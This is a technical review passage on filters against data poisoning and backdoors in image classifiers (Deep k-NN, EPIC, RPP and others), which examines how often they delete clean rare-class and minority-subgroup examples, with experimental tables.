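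In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, activation clustering reduced accuracy more than spectral signatures did. Accuracy fell from 95.0% to 90.9% with a full training run and from 92.5% to 84.2% with a short one. The paper does not report how many images the filter removed, but a drop of eight points is consistent with it deleting large parts of several classes.

### Deep k-NN

Deep k-NN deletes a training image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours, the training images with the closest representations. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2019) designed it for attacks that leave labels correct but alter the pixels. Such an attack might alter a picture of a frog so that its representation is surrounded by those of planes.

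By this rule, the clean images at risk are those whose label and position disagree. They include accidentally mislabelled images and images near the boundary between two classes, such as a cat that the network represents much like a dog. This is an inference from the rule, since Peri and colleagues do not list the clean images they lost. It fits the one example they describe, a plot of one attack in which the filter deleted only two clean images, both far from the rest of their class.

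A rare subgroup may be safer here than under spectral signatures. If it lies far from the average of its class but is still closer to that class than to any other, its neighbours will have the right label and the filter will keep it. A subgroup is at risk when it lies among another class. Peri and colleagues point out that n poisoned images there will lose the vote if k is more than 2n, and the same is true of n clean images. Suppose that a network represents 100 correctly labelled photographs of an unusual dog breed in the middle of the cats. If k is 50, most of each photograph's neighbours could be others of the same breed, and the filter might keep them, but if k is 5,000, most of the neighbours would be cats and the filter would remove the dogs.

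Peri and colleagues recommend setting k between one and two times the number of images in a class. A larger k removes more clean data, because an image can't have more neighbours with its own label than there are other images in its class. In their tests, accuracy dropped sharply once k was more than four times the class size.

They report two main tests on CIFAR-10:

- In the first, they filtered 16 training sets with 50 poisoned images each, with k at 5,000. The filter removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images and 0.6% of the clean ones. On the full dataset of 50,000 images, this rate means about 300 clean images for every 50 poisoned ones.
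- In the second, the defender had an already trained network and adapted it with only 500 images, five of them poisoned. With k at 50, the filter removed all 510 poisoned images over 102 attacks, along with 4.3% of the clean images, or about 21 each time.

Peri and colleagues attribute the higher rate in the second test to the attack, which made every filter they tried delete more clean images. A filter that deletes the images farthest from their class average removed 9.1% of the clean images in that test and caught almost as much of the poison as Deep k-NN. Average accuracy with Deep k-NN was 93.9%, about the same as without a filter.

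### EPIC

EPIC, the filter that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2022, deletes examples while the model is training. It works with gradients. The gradient of an example is the direction in which training on that example would change the model. The filter has five steps:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the data.
2. In each class, choose a set of central examples so that every other example has a similar gradient to at least one of them. Over all classes, the central examples number between 10% and 30% of the dataset.
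3. Assign every example to the central example with the closest gradient.
4. Delete each central example that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Train for a few more epochs and repeat from the second step.

A poisoned image should end up isolated. The attack requires its gradient to resemble that of the attacker's target image, which belongs to another class, so the poisoned image moves away from its own class during training. The poisoned images do not group together either, because each starts from a different photograph and moves differently.

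According to Yang and colleagues, this only happens to the poisoned images that the attack needs. They searched combinations of 500 poisoned images for the smallest set that still made the attack work. About 8% of the images were enough when they trained a network from scratch, but about 90% were necessary under transfer learning, where the defender keeps an existing network and trains only its last layer. The remaining images never came close to imitating the target, and their gradients formed larger groups that EPIC does not remove.

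Any clean example whose gradient differs from the rest of its class is at risk in the same way. Yang and colleagues do not describe the clean examples their method removed, but they report that clean examples gather into larger groups as training goes on. An image that the model learns slowly may therefore be alone at an early check and be removed before the model has learned it. This fits the finding that EPIC deletes members of the smallest subgroup about as often as it deletes poison.

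Yang and colleagues compared EPIC with two other filters, one that deleted the examples with the highest loss and one that deleted those on which the model was least confident. Both removed more clean data than EPIC and missed most of the poison that mattered.

They also prove that training with EPIC behaves much like training on all the data. Under standard assumptions about the loss, after t steps it satisfies

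L(t) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ L(0) + (2ρG − ρ²)/(2μ)

Here L is the training loss, η is the size of each training step, and μ measures how reliably a step reduces the loss. The largest size the gradient can reach is G, and ρ is the most that the deletions can change the size of the overall gradient. If ρ is zero, the second term disappears and the bound is the usual one for the full dataset.

This guarantee offers little assurance about rare examples because it concerns the total loss, and a handful of isolated examples hardly affects the overall gradient. EPIC could delete every member of a small group and still keep ρ close to zero.

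In tests, the loss of accuracy from EPIC depended on how the defender trained the model. With training from scratch, EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to about 2% or less, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 92.5% when the central examples made up 10% of the data, and to 87.1% when they made up 30%. Accuracy did not fall under transfer learning.

### Filters that suspect easily learned examples

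Some filters are based on the opposite assumption, that poison is unusually easy to learn. A trigger is a simple pattern that always comes with the same label, so a model may learn it before it learns to recognise a bird. Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 method, relies on this. According to Yang and colleagues, it identifies the backdoor early in training, then reverses its effect by adjusting the model in the direction that increases its error.

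The clean images that a model learns early are usually typical ones, such as a plane seen from the side against a blue sky. A filter that targets images learned early should therefore mostly remove typical images by mistake, leaving rare or hard ones fairly safe. Losing typical images should also do less harm, since a dataset is likely to contain many similar pictures of planes. This is a prediction from the method's design, not a measured rate.

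Confusion Training, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a model on the suspect data together with clean images that have random labels. The random labels make ordinary images harder to learn, so any examples that the model still fits well are probably poisoned. In 2026 tests by Han and colleagues, Confusion Training gave the highest accuracy of five filters against gradient matching, at 90.4–91.2%, and the attack succeeded 10–15% of the time. It was much weaker against bullseye polytope, an attack that surrounds the target image with poisoned ones in the network's representation and still succeeded in 25–70% of trials.

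FLARE, published in 2025, looks for abnormal activity in every hidden layer. It splits the dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable one as poison. Han and colleagues tested it on the same four backdoor attacks as SPECTRE. It reduced the attacks' success rates from about 90% or more to between 5% and 10%, but accuracy also fell, from about 95% to between 46% and 55%.

Han and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the amount of data that FLARE discarded, but do not say how many images it removed. The damage must have reached well beyond one class, because a model that misclassified every image in one class and performed normally on the others would still score about 85%. A filter that splits a whole dataset into two clusters and has no quota can delete a very large share of the data if it picks the wrong cluster, or if the cluster with the poison also contains many clean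 images.

### Removal counts in a 2026 comparison

Han and colleagues also counted what several filters removed from CIFAR-10 when 500 of its 50,000 images were poisoned. They used three attacks that leave labels correct, each at three strengths, and averaged the counts over 20 runs per setting. Two attacks targeted transfer learning, and the third, gradient matching, targeted a network trained from scratch. The table gives the range of those averages.

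| Filter | Training | Images removed | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | Transfer | 221–406 | 34–219 | 187–188 |
| Deep k-NN | From scratch | 205–242 | 19–56 | 186 |
| Meta-Sift | Transfer | 1,000 | 30–105 | 895–970 |
| Meta-Sift | From scratch | 1,000 | 24–59 | 941–976 |
| EPIC | Transfer | 9,190–9,290 | 374–481 | 8,736–8,863 |
| EPIC | From scratch | 19,405–20,174 | 57–60 | 19,347–20,115 |
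| SAGE | Transfer | 769–995 | 490–500 | 272–506 |
| SAGE | From scratch | 827–897 | 480–496 | 331–417 |

The comparison was uneven for two of these filters. SAGE is Han and colleagues' own method, and it used 22 images whose status was already known, including two poisoned ones. Meta-Sift was at a disadvantage because it is designed to pick out a small clean subset, whereas Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse and deleted the 1,000 images at the bottom.

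EPIC removed by far the most clean images, although Yang and colleagues had described the number lost as small. Under transfer learning, it deleted about 18% of the clean images and caught most of the poison. When the model was trained from scratch, it deleted about 40% of the clean images and only 12% of the poisoned ones. Removing 40% of the dataset at random would have caught about 200 poisoned images, more than three times as many as EPIC did.

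Even so, gradient matching succeeded in only 5–10% of trials after EPIC, down from at least 75% without a filter. This could be because few of the poisoned images matter. If 8% of the 500 are effective, that is about 40 images, and EPIC removed nearly 60. Under transfer learning, 90% would be effective, or 450 images, which is within the range that EPIC removed. The numbers fit this explanation well, but Han and colleagues did not check whether the images EPIC caught were the effective ones, or whether deleting 40% of the data at random would alone have weakened the attack.

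Deep k-NN removed the fewest images, and between 46% and 91% of them were clean. This share varied almost entirely because the number of poisoned images removed ranged from 19 to 219. The number of clean images removed stayed between 186 and 188 in all nine settings, or about 0.4% of the clean data. The filter may have removed mostly the same clean images each time, because their labels disagree with their neighbours' regardless of the attack. If so, a person could check them once and restore the good ones. The true positive rate was between 4% and 44%, far below the 99% or more in Peri and colleagues' tests.

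For the networks trained from scratch in this comparison, accuracy was about 95% without a filter and about 90% with Deep k-NN, although Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the dataset. Removing so few images is unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, and in Yang and colleagues' shorter training run, Deep k-NN lowered it by only 0.6 points. Some other difference in how Han and colleagues trained the filtered models may have lowered the accuracy of all of them, so the differences between filters are probably more reliable than the drop from the unfiltered accuracy. At the middle attack strength, SAGE and EPIC both reduced the attack success rate to 5%, but SAGE removed only 897 images while EPIC removed 20,174. Accuracy was 89.9% with SAGE and 87.9% with EPIC.

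Han and colleagues repeated one attack on Tiny ImageNet, poisoning 250 of its 100,000 training images, which span 200 classes. EPIC deleted 40,036 images, including 87 of the poisoned ones. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%, and the attack still succeeded in 30% of trials, the same rate as before. Yang and colleagues had tested EPIC against the same type of attack on the same dataset in 2022, and the success rate fell from 40% to zero in their ten trials.

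## Rare classes in imbalanced datasets

Most of the counts so far come from CIFAR-10, whose classes are all the same size. Lin and colleagues studied imbalanced classes by deleting images from standard datasets, producing imbalance ratios (largest class size over smallest) of up to 200.

The imbalanced datasets followed two designs. In the long-tailed one, class sizes shrink by a constant factor from one class to the next. In the stepped one, one class keeps all its images and the others all shrink to the same small size. When the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest, a long-tailed CIFAR-10 has classes of 5,000, 2,997, 1,797 and so on down to 50, or about 12,400 images in total. The stepped version has one class of 5,000 and nine classes of 50.

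### How unequal class sizes mislead a filter

Statistics for a small class are noisy. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the average of a class of 50 is ten times as uncertain as that of a class of 5,000. An attacker can also move a small class's average more easily. Five poisoned images ten units from the class average shift it by 0.9 units in a class of 50 clean images, but by 0.01 in a class of 5,000. Peri and colleagues mention this weakness in filters that measure distance from a class average.

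Removing the same number of examples from every class harms rare classes more directly. Under the spectral signatures rule, a defender who suspects up to 20 poisoned images deletes 30 from each class, which is 0.6% of a class of 5,000 but 60% of a class of 50.

A single threshold for the whole dataset has a different problem, because the large classes supply most of the scores that determine it. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) explains that networks learn to recognise large classes first and tend to mistake tail-class images for them, so a correctly labelled tail image can have a high loss, just as a mislabelled image would. The paper concerns accidental labelling errors, not poison, but loss-based poison filters use the same score. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten methods for coping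 with wrong labels on seven medical datasets and found that class imbalance remained a difficulty. Their proposed improvement includes a separate threshold for each class.

Deep k-NN takes a vote among an image's nearest neighbours, which favours the largest class. If a defender runs it on the stepped CIFAR-10 above with k at 5,000, the size of the largest class and within the range that Peri and colleagues recommend, an image from a small class has at most 49 neighbours with its own label. At most 400 more can come from the other small classes, so at least 4,551 come from the large class. The filter therefore deletes all 450 images in the nine small classes, however well the network separates them. If it deleted nothing else, its false positive rate over the whole dataset would be about 8%.

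### Three filters on imbalanced MNIST

Lin and colleagues tested three filters on versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with stepped class sizes. The attacker put a trigger on images from the small classes and relabelled them as the large class. Imbalance makes this attack easier because the model is already biased towards the large class. In one highly imbalanced dataset, 18 poisoned images (0.3% of the data) were enough to push the attack's success rate above 95%, which leaves a filter very few poisoned images to find.

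The first filter, activation clustering, splits each class in two and looks for a suspicious half. ASSET picks out the most suspicious images in each small training batch. SCALE-UP flags images whose predicted class stays the same when their pixel values are scaled up. Each cell below gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate over the whole dataset.

| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
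|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

At an imbalance ratio of 100, SCALE-UP still caught all the poison but also deleted 84.3% of the clean images. ASSET removed clean images at a higher rate than poisoned ones. Activation clustering removed less clean data as the imbalance grew, but only because it removed less data overall. At a ratio of 200, all three filters found almost no poison.

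Most of the clean images lost at a ratio of 100 came from the large class, not the rare ones. The nine small classes together made up about 8% of the data, so even if SCALE-UP deleted every image in them, it must also have deleted about 83% of the large class. The same calculation for ASSET gives at least 48%. This fits Lin and colleagues' explanation for SCALE-UP, which is that a biased model consistently predicts the large class for clean images too, so a stable prediction is no longer a sign of poison.

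They attribute ASSET's failure to batches that contain little or no poison. With 18 poisoned images among about 6,270, for example, roughly two-thirds of batches of 128 would contain none. They do not explain why SCALE-UP suddenly stopped flagging anything at a ratio of 200. This may be specific to MNIST, since SCALE-UP still flagged 54.1% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 at the same ratio and against the same type of attack.

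### How RPP sets its threshold

Lin and colleagues designed RPP, short for randomized probability perturbation, to score each image without using statistics about its class. An attacker needs a trigger that works reliably, so the model's prediction for a poisoned image should survive some random noise. Ordinary features are usually more fragile. The filter works as follows:

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data.
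2. Record the probabilities that the model gives to each class for an image.
3. Add random noise to the image and find the largest change in any class's probability. Repeat with fresh noise, three times in most of the experiments, and average the results.
4. Compute the same score for a reference set of n clean images.
5. Flag any suspect image whose score is at or below the ⌈α(n + 1)⌉-th lowest score in the reference set, where α is the error rate the defender is aiming for.

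If noise lowers the probability of "bird" from 0.70 to 0.40 and no other class's probability changes by more, that trial counts as 0.30. For a poisoned image, the largest change might be only from 0.99 to 0.98, which counts as 0.01.

The last two steps use conformal prediction, a family of methods that set a threshold by ranking held-out examples. With 100 reference images and α at 5%, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution as the reference images, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of ranking among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, this chance is at most α + 1/(n + 1) for n reference images, which is 6.0% here.

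This is an average over possible reference sets. The false positive rate for one set of 100 images would usually be between about 2% and 11%.

### Measured false positive rates

Lin and colleagues compared RPP with 12 other filters on stepped versions of CIFAR-10. The figures below are averages over ten attacks, with the true positive rate first. IBD-PSC, one of the strongest competitors, checks whether a prediction stays stable when the defender scales the model's parameters.

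| Filter | Ratio 1 | Ratio 100 | Ratio 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 66% / 11% | 15% / 2% | 0% / 2% |
| SCALE-UP | 79% / 21% | 53% / 29% | 25% / 25% |
| IBD-PSC | 91% / 10% | 63% / 19% | 43% / 24% |
| RPP | 95% / 9% | 71% / 13% | 59% / 13% |

RPP did best, but it still missed about two-fifths of the poisoned images at a ratio of 200. At that ratio, SCALE-UP removed poisoned and clean images at the same average rate, so it did no better than deleting images at random.

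RPP's false positive rates were often well above the 6% bound. They reached 24.9% in one CIFAR-10 attack at a ratio of 100. On a 50-class subset of TinyImageNet, they ranged from 2.0% to 31.2% with the main network and reached 36.6% with another. Lin and colleagues also tested ten classes from iNaturalist, a naturally imbalanced collection of wildlife photographs, where the rates ranged from 10.9% to 24.3% across six attacks.

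Chance variation in the reference set cannot explain rates that high. One possible cause is that the reference set had different class proportions from the suspect data. When Lin and colleagues matched the proportions, the rates on TinyImageNet fell to between 1.7% and 4.7%, but some attacks on CIFAR-10 still produced rates above 20%. Another possible cause is that the preliminary model trains on the suspect images but not on the reference images, so clean images in the two sets may score differently. The bound did hold in a separate check on CIFAR-10, where both the reference and test images came from 1,000 clean images set aside beforehand.

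Lin and colleagues do not break down the false positive rates by class, but they acknowledge that an unrepresentative reference set could make the rates uneven, especially for underrepresented groups. Their thresholds may indicate which classes lose images. The threshold was about 0.5 for balanced data but only about 0.001 at an imbalance ratio of 200, so some clean predictions hardly changed under noise. These probably belonged to the large class, which a biased model would keep predicting despite the noise. If so, RPP may be relatively safe for tail classes, but only a count of false positives by class could confirm it.

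### What an overall guarantee leaves open

Even if the bound held exactly, it would not protect any particular class. Suppose a class makes up 2% of the clean data and a filter deletes the whole class. The overall false positive rate can still be 5% if the filter deletes about 3.1% of the rest. In a stepped dataset with ten classes and a ratio of 200, the nine small classes together make up 4.3% of the images. A filter could delete all nine, plus 0.7% of the large class, and still meet a 5% limit.

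The general theory has the same gap. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a rule for detecting outliers that limits the overall chance of flagging a clean example to α. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops a stronger guarantee that holds for the defender's particular reference data, rather than on average over possible draws. This guarantee still covers clean data as a whole, not each class.

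Experiments with conformal prediction show how uneven the errors can be across classes. The method normally gives each image a set of plausible labels, made up of every label whose score for that image is at or below a threshold. A filter using the same rule would delete a correctly labelled image whenever this set left out the true label. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) aimed to include the true label for 90% of ImageNet images and did so for 89.8% overall. The figure was 99.2% for flamingos but only 50.8% for water jugs, so a filter with the same scores and threshold would delete almost half of the clean water jug images.

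*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) reports larger differences in Pl@ntNet-300K, a very long-tailed collection of plant photographs covering 1,081 species. With the same 90% target, 421 species had rates below 50%. The figures for individual species are rough because 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images. The models in both studies had not trained on the images they scored. A filter usually scores its own training data, where losses are lower, so its error rates could differ.

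### Guarantees for each class

One solution is to set a separate threshold for each class from reference images of that class. The false positive limit α then applies to every class, but each tail class needs at least 1/α − 1 reference images, which is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. If a class has fewer, *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) sets its threshold to infinity, so a filter following the same rule could not delete anything from that class, including poison.

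This requirement is hard to meet in a dataset like the stepped CIFAR-10 with a ratio of 200, where each small class has only 25 images. A defender would need 19 more that are known to be clean. A random reference set of 100 images, the size RPP uses, would contain about four images from all nine small classes combined. Even a balanced set of 100 would have only ten per class.

The threshold can still be unreliable when a class meets the minimum. In the 2023 paper, Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten reference images and a 10% limit has an 11% chance of a true error rate above 20%. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) also describes thresholds for tail classes as highly unreliable.

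Separate thresholds can also let in a lot of bad data. On Pl@ntNet, Ding and colleagues found that separate thresholds left no species with a rate below 50%, but the average image then had 780 acceptable labels out of 1,081. A random species label would pass such a filter about 72% of the time. With a single threshold, the average image had 1.57 acceptable labels, and a random label would pass less than 0.2% of the time.

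One compromise between these extremes is to pool classes with similar scores and set a threshold for each pool. Classes with too little data to join a pool fall back on the overall threshold, so the rarest get no extra protection. Another is to divide each predicted probability by the class's share of the data before applying a single threshold. On Pl@ntNet this reduced the number of species below 50% from 421 to 180, while the average number of acceptable labels rose only to 2.57. These experiments did not include poison, and an attacker who used a rare label would benefit from the same leniency.

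### Copying rare images before the vote

For Deep k-NN, Peri and colleagues tested a simpler correction that needs no reference set. If the largest class has N images and another has n, they copy each image in the smaller class until it appears N/n times. Every class then has the same number of votes.

The researchers tested this in their earlier setting, where the defender adapts a trained network with 500 images, 50 from each class. The five poisoned images were ships, altered so that the network would represent them among the frogs. They then reduced the number of frogs and kept k at 100. Without copying, the defence became less reliable below about 35 frogs, because the remaining frogs could not outvote the poisoned ships. When copying was added, the defence stopped nearly every attack, however few frogs there were.

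The same test can also remove clean frog images. If the dataset has only ten frogs, at most nine of each frog's 100 nearest neighbours share its label. The other 91 or more come from nine classes, so at least one class supplies 11 or more. That class outnumbers the frogs, and the filter deletes every frog. Copying prevents this guaranteed loss. It also improved average accuracy by 8% when the classes were most unequal, although some of that gain may have come from giving frogs more weight in training. A combined measure of missed poison and lost clean images improved only slightly.

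The network had learned its representations from 48,000 balanced images, so the test does not show whether copying would work if the representations also came from imbalanced data. The poison also carried the label of a full-sized class. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2024) points out that poisoned images can dominate a tail class if the attacker uses that class's label. Copying would then multiply the poison too. A class with 20 genuine and 30 poisoned images, copied up to 5,000, would contain 3,000 poisoned copies. If the poisoned copies lay close together and k was 5,000, they would win the vote and the filter would keep them.

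## Underrepresented subgroups

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran the EPIC filter on photographs with known subgroups and recorded what share of each subgroup it deleted, because class totals cannot show losses within a small subgroup.

### The datasets and the attacks

The images came from Waterbirds, which has 4,795 training images, and CelebA, which has 162,770. The main EPIC experiments used a random tenth of CelebA, about 16,300 images.

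| Waterbirds | Share | CelebA (one tenth) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 72.0% | Non-blond women | 44.7% |
| Water birds on water | 22.0% | Non-blond men | 39.6% |
| Land birds on water | 3.8% | Blond women | 13.8% |
| Water birds on land | 1.2% | Blond men | 0.9% |
| Poison | 1.0% | Poison | 1.0% |

The smallest groups are water birds on land, with fewer than 60 images, and blond men, with about 150, so each group is about as large as the set of poisoned images.

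The experiments used three attacks:

- The backdoor attack pastes a white square of 25 by 25 pixels near the bottom right corner of a picture and gives the picture a false label.
- The subpopulation attack adds mislabelled examples of one group, which here made up 2% of the data.
- Gradient matching, which leaves labels correct, had five target images here instead of one.

All three attacks put the poison in the same class as the smallest group. In the CelebA backdoor attack, the poisoned images show non-blond men with the label "blond", so they have the same label and sex as the genuine blond men. The overlap is even greater with gradient matching, because the attacker makes the poison from pictures in the smallest group. These choices make it harder for a filter to tell the poison from the smallest group, and an attack on a different class might cause less confusion.

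### What EPIC deleted

EPIC looks for examples with isolated gradients. In all four experiments (three attacks on Waterbirds and the backdoor attack on CelebA), it deleted the smallest group at about the same rate as the poison. By the time it had deleted nearly all of the poison, it had also deleted most of the smallest group. The large groups lost a much smaller share of their images.

Land birds on water fell in between. They may have done better than water birds on land because there are more of them. There are about 180, over three times as many, so each picture is more likely to have similar ones and less likely to be isolated. Their share of the class does not explain the difference, since each group makes up about 5% of its own class. Water birds also share their class with the poison, which might explain the difference instead, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

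### Three versions of the filter

EPIC also deletes many images from the large groups, so low accuracy on a small group after filtering could have several causes. To isolate the effect of deleting minority examples, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared EPIC as designed with the version that spared underrepresented examples and a third version that deleted them as early as possible. The table gives the average and standard deviation of worst-group accuracy over three runs.

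| Dataset and attack | Minority protected | As designed | Minority deleted early |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, backdoor | 54.8 ± 3.2% | 40.5 ± 4.5% | 34.8 ± 1.1% |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0 ± 2.5% | 55.8 ± 6.0% | 50.7 ± 6.9% |
| Waterbirds, subpopulation | 59.1 ± 3.0% | 55.3 ± 3.2% | 48.1 ± 7.3% |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2 ± 2.0% | 43.5 ± 7.8% | 44.3 ± 8.3% |

The CelebA result is hard to attribute to chance. Protecting the minority raised worst-group accuracy by 14.3 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. Average accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% in all three versions.

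The Waterbirds results are much less certain. Protection raised worst-group accuracy by 3.2, 3.8 and 6.7 points in the three attacks, but the standard errors are between 2.5 and 4.7 points, so any one of these gains could be chance. With gradient matching, the filter that deleted the minority early did slightly better than the filter as designed. But the average gain from protection across the three attacks is 4.6 points, with a standard error of about 2.2 if the runs were independent, which suggests a real but smaller effect than on CelebA.

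The comparison does not include an unfiltered version, so the 14.3 points do not measure how much EPIC lowers accuracy on the minority. The protected version still deletes images from the large groups, which increases the minority's share of the remaining data and may improve the model's accuracy on the minority. Part of the gap could therefore come from that improvement instead of damage from the ordinary filter.

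In other experiments in the paper, ordinary training on the full CelebA dataset, with no filter and up to 2% subpopulation poison, gave a worst-group accuracy between 41.1% and 47.2%. EPIC as designed gave 43.6% on the full dataset under the backdoor attack. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but it gives no sign that EPIC made the model much less accurate on blond men than training without a filter.

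### Larger datasets and different amounts of poison

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with more of the data:

| Share of CelebA used | Minority protected | As designed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.8 ± 3.2% | 40.5 ± 4.5% | 14.3 points |
| 20% | 52.3 ± 1.6% | 43.1 ± 5.5% | 9.2 points |
| 50% | 50.3 ± 1.9% | 46.4 ± 2.8% | 3.9 points |
| 100% | 45.9 ± 5.8% | 43.6 ± 3.0% | 2.3 points |

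The paper describes the gap as persistent, but it shrinks steadily as the dataset grows. At the largest size, the gap could easily be zero, given the standard error of about 3.8 points. Blond men make up the same share of the full dataset, but there are about 1,500 of them instead of 150. Perhaps enough of them survive the filter, or perhaps EPIC deletes a smaller fraction of a larger group. The paper does not report deletion rates for the larger subsets, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

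The gap also shrinks partly because the protected model fell from 54.8% to 45.9% with more data. More photographs of blond men should have improved it, so something else about training must have changed along with the size of the dataset.

On Waterbirds, protection was worth 3.6 points with 0.5% backdoor poison, 3.2 points with 1% and 0.3 points with 2%. Results varied too much between runs for these figures to establish a trend.

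### Methods that amplify poison

Group-robustness methods such as Just Train Twice do the opposite of filtering by giving suspected minority examples more weight. In experiments, Just Train Twice repeated each selected example 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA. GEORGE clusters the representations within each class, treats each cluster as a group, and trains a second model to do well on whichever group it handles worst.

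Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues counted the share of each group that the two methods selected:

| Method and dataset | Poison | Smallest group | Large groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | 98.2–100% | 94.6–96.2% | 4.8–5.4% |
| Just Train Twice, CelebA | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

Both methods selected poison slightly more often than the group they are meant to help. The large groups make up 98% of CelebA, so selecting even 9.8% of them brings in many ordinary photographs. These rates imply that only about 8% of the selected photographs showed blond men, while about 9% were poison. Repeating the selected photographs 50 times would raise the poison's share of the training data from 1% to about 7.5%.

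On CelebA, keeping the poison out of the repeated set cut the attack success rate from 97.7% to 0.3%. When the researchers instead forced all of the poison into the set, the rate stayed at 97.7%, so the unmodified method already helped the attacker about as much as it could. Worst-group accuracy was about 79% in all three versions, so a developer who checked the model's accuracy on each group would not have noticed the attack.

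The effect was smaller on Waterbirds. The backdoor attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with Just Train Twice and 15.8% with GEORGE, compared with 0.5% or less when the researchers kept the poison out. With a larger network, Just Train Twice raised the rate from 0.9% to 70.6%. The gradient matching result is weak evidence for or against the effect, because its success rates of 20.0% and 13.3% correspond to three and two of the 15 target images.

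Attacks succeeded most often when the poison was made from groups the model had learned well. The success rate was 97.7% when the attacker started from non-blond men, the group the model fits best, but only 0.1% when the attacker started from blond men. A likely explanation is that the model already mistakes many blond men for non-blond, so a false "not blond" label agrees with its prediction and Just Train Twice would not select the picture. This fits the earlier theorem about loss, in which the most suspicious poison comes from the best-fitted group. However, an attacker does not need to know the groups, since attacks that drew their pictures from a whole class still succeeded 90.7% and 97.3% of the time.

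Poison can also undo the benefit of these methods. In subpopulation attacks on CelebA, Just Train Twice had a worst-group accuracy of 83.3% with 0.5% poison but only 48.2% with 2%, close to the 45.6% that ordinary training reached with 2% poison. Running EPIC first does not solve this problem, because settings that stop the attack also remove most of the minority examples.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect several other group-robustness methods to have the same weakness, including those that look for disagreement between models, since models tend to disagree about hard examples. They also tested STRIP, which screens a finished model's inputs instead of its training data, on a model trained with Just Train Twice. No threshold caught the triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones.

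### Client updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several data holders, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a server that averages the updates. A malicious client can send a harmful update, so some servers use robust rules that limit the influence of unusual values. For each parameter, the median rule takes the middle value among the clients, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. SparseFed changes only a small fraction of the parameters at each step.

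Rejecting client updates is related to filtering but is a different operation. A poison filter evaluates individual examples, but the server receives only updates, each of which combines everything a client has learned from its data. When the server rejects an update, it discards the influence of the client's common and rare examples together, but only for that round. Results about rejected updates therefore don't give a false positive rate for examples.

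Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues simulated 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and compared robust rules with ordinary averaging. The table shows by how many percentage points each rule lowered accuracy. Momentum carries part of the earlier updates into the next one.

| Rule | Minority examples | Drop in worst-group accuracy | Drop in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Spread over all clients | 23.7 ± 7.3 | −0.2 ± 0.3 |
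| Trimmed mean | Spread over all clients | 45.7 ± 8.8 | 10.6 ± 3.5 |
| SparseFed, no momentum | Spread over all clients | 45.4 ± 27.7 | 11.0 ± 17.7 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Spread over all clients | 42.7 ± 24.3 | 19.0 ± 14.6 |
| SparseFed, momentum | Held by 10% of clients | 55.1 ± 21.6 | 12.3 ± 16.3 |

The median gives the clearest evidence of uneven harm, because worst-group accuracy fell by 24 points while average accuracy did not fall. The other rules damaged the model more generally. SparseFed's results also varied so much between runs that it is unclear whether concentrating the minority examples in a few clients made the loss worse.

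The minority suffered even when its examples were spread over all the clients, which should have kept any client from looking unusual. This is possibly because a very small group can still be unevenly represented among ten clients. If only two or three of them have enough of its examples to push a parameter in a certain direction, the median will filter out the push. The trimmed mean in these tests dropped the two highest and two lowest of the ten values, so it could have the same effect.

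A small client does not always lose influence under a robust rule. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) tested such rules on three medical datasets divided among four or six real hospitals or regions. In the heart disease data, the smallest hospital had 30 training patients and sent the most unusual updates. With no attacker present, the robust rules gave it between 49% and 66% of an equal share of influence.

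The opposite happened with images of skin lesions. The largest centre held 53% of the training images and sent unusual updates, so the median cut its influence to 48% of an equal share, while the smallest centre gained influence. The geometric median, a related rule that finds a central point among whole updates, raised accuracy on the smallest centre's patients from 76.6% to 91.3%. Malkani concludes that the rules penalize whichever client's updates lie farthest from the others, whatever its size. These experiments used simple linear models, and the heart disease data had only four hospitals, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

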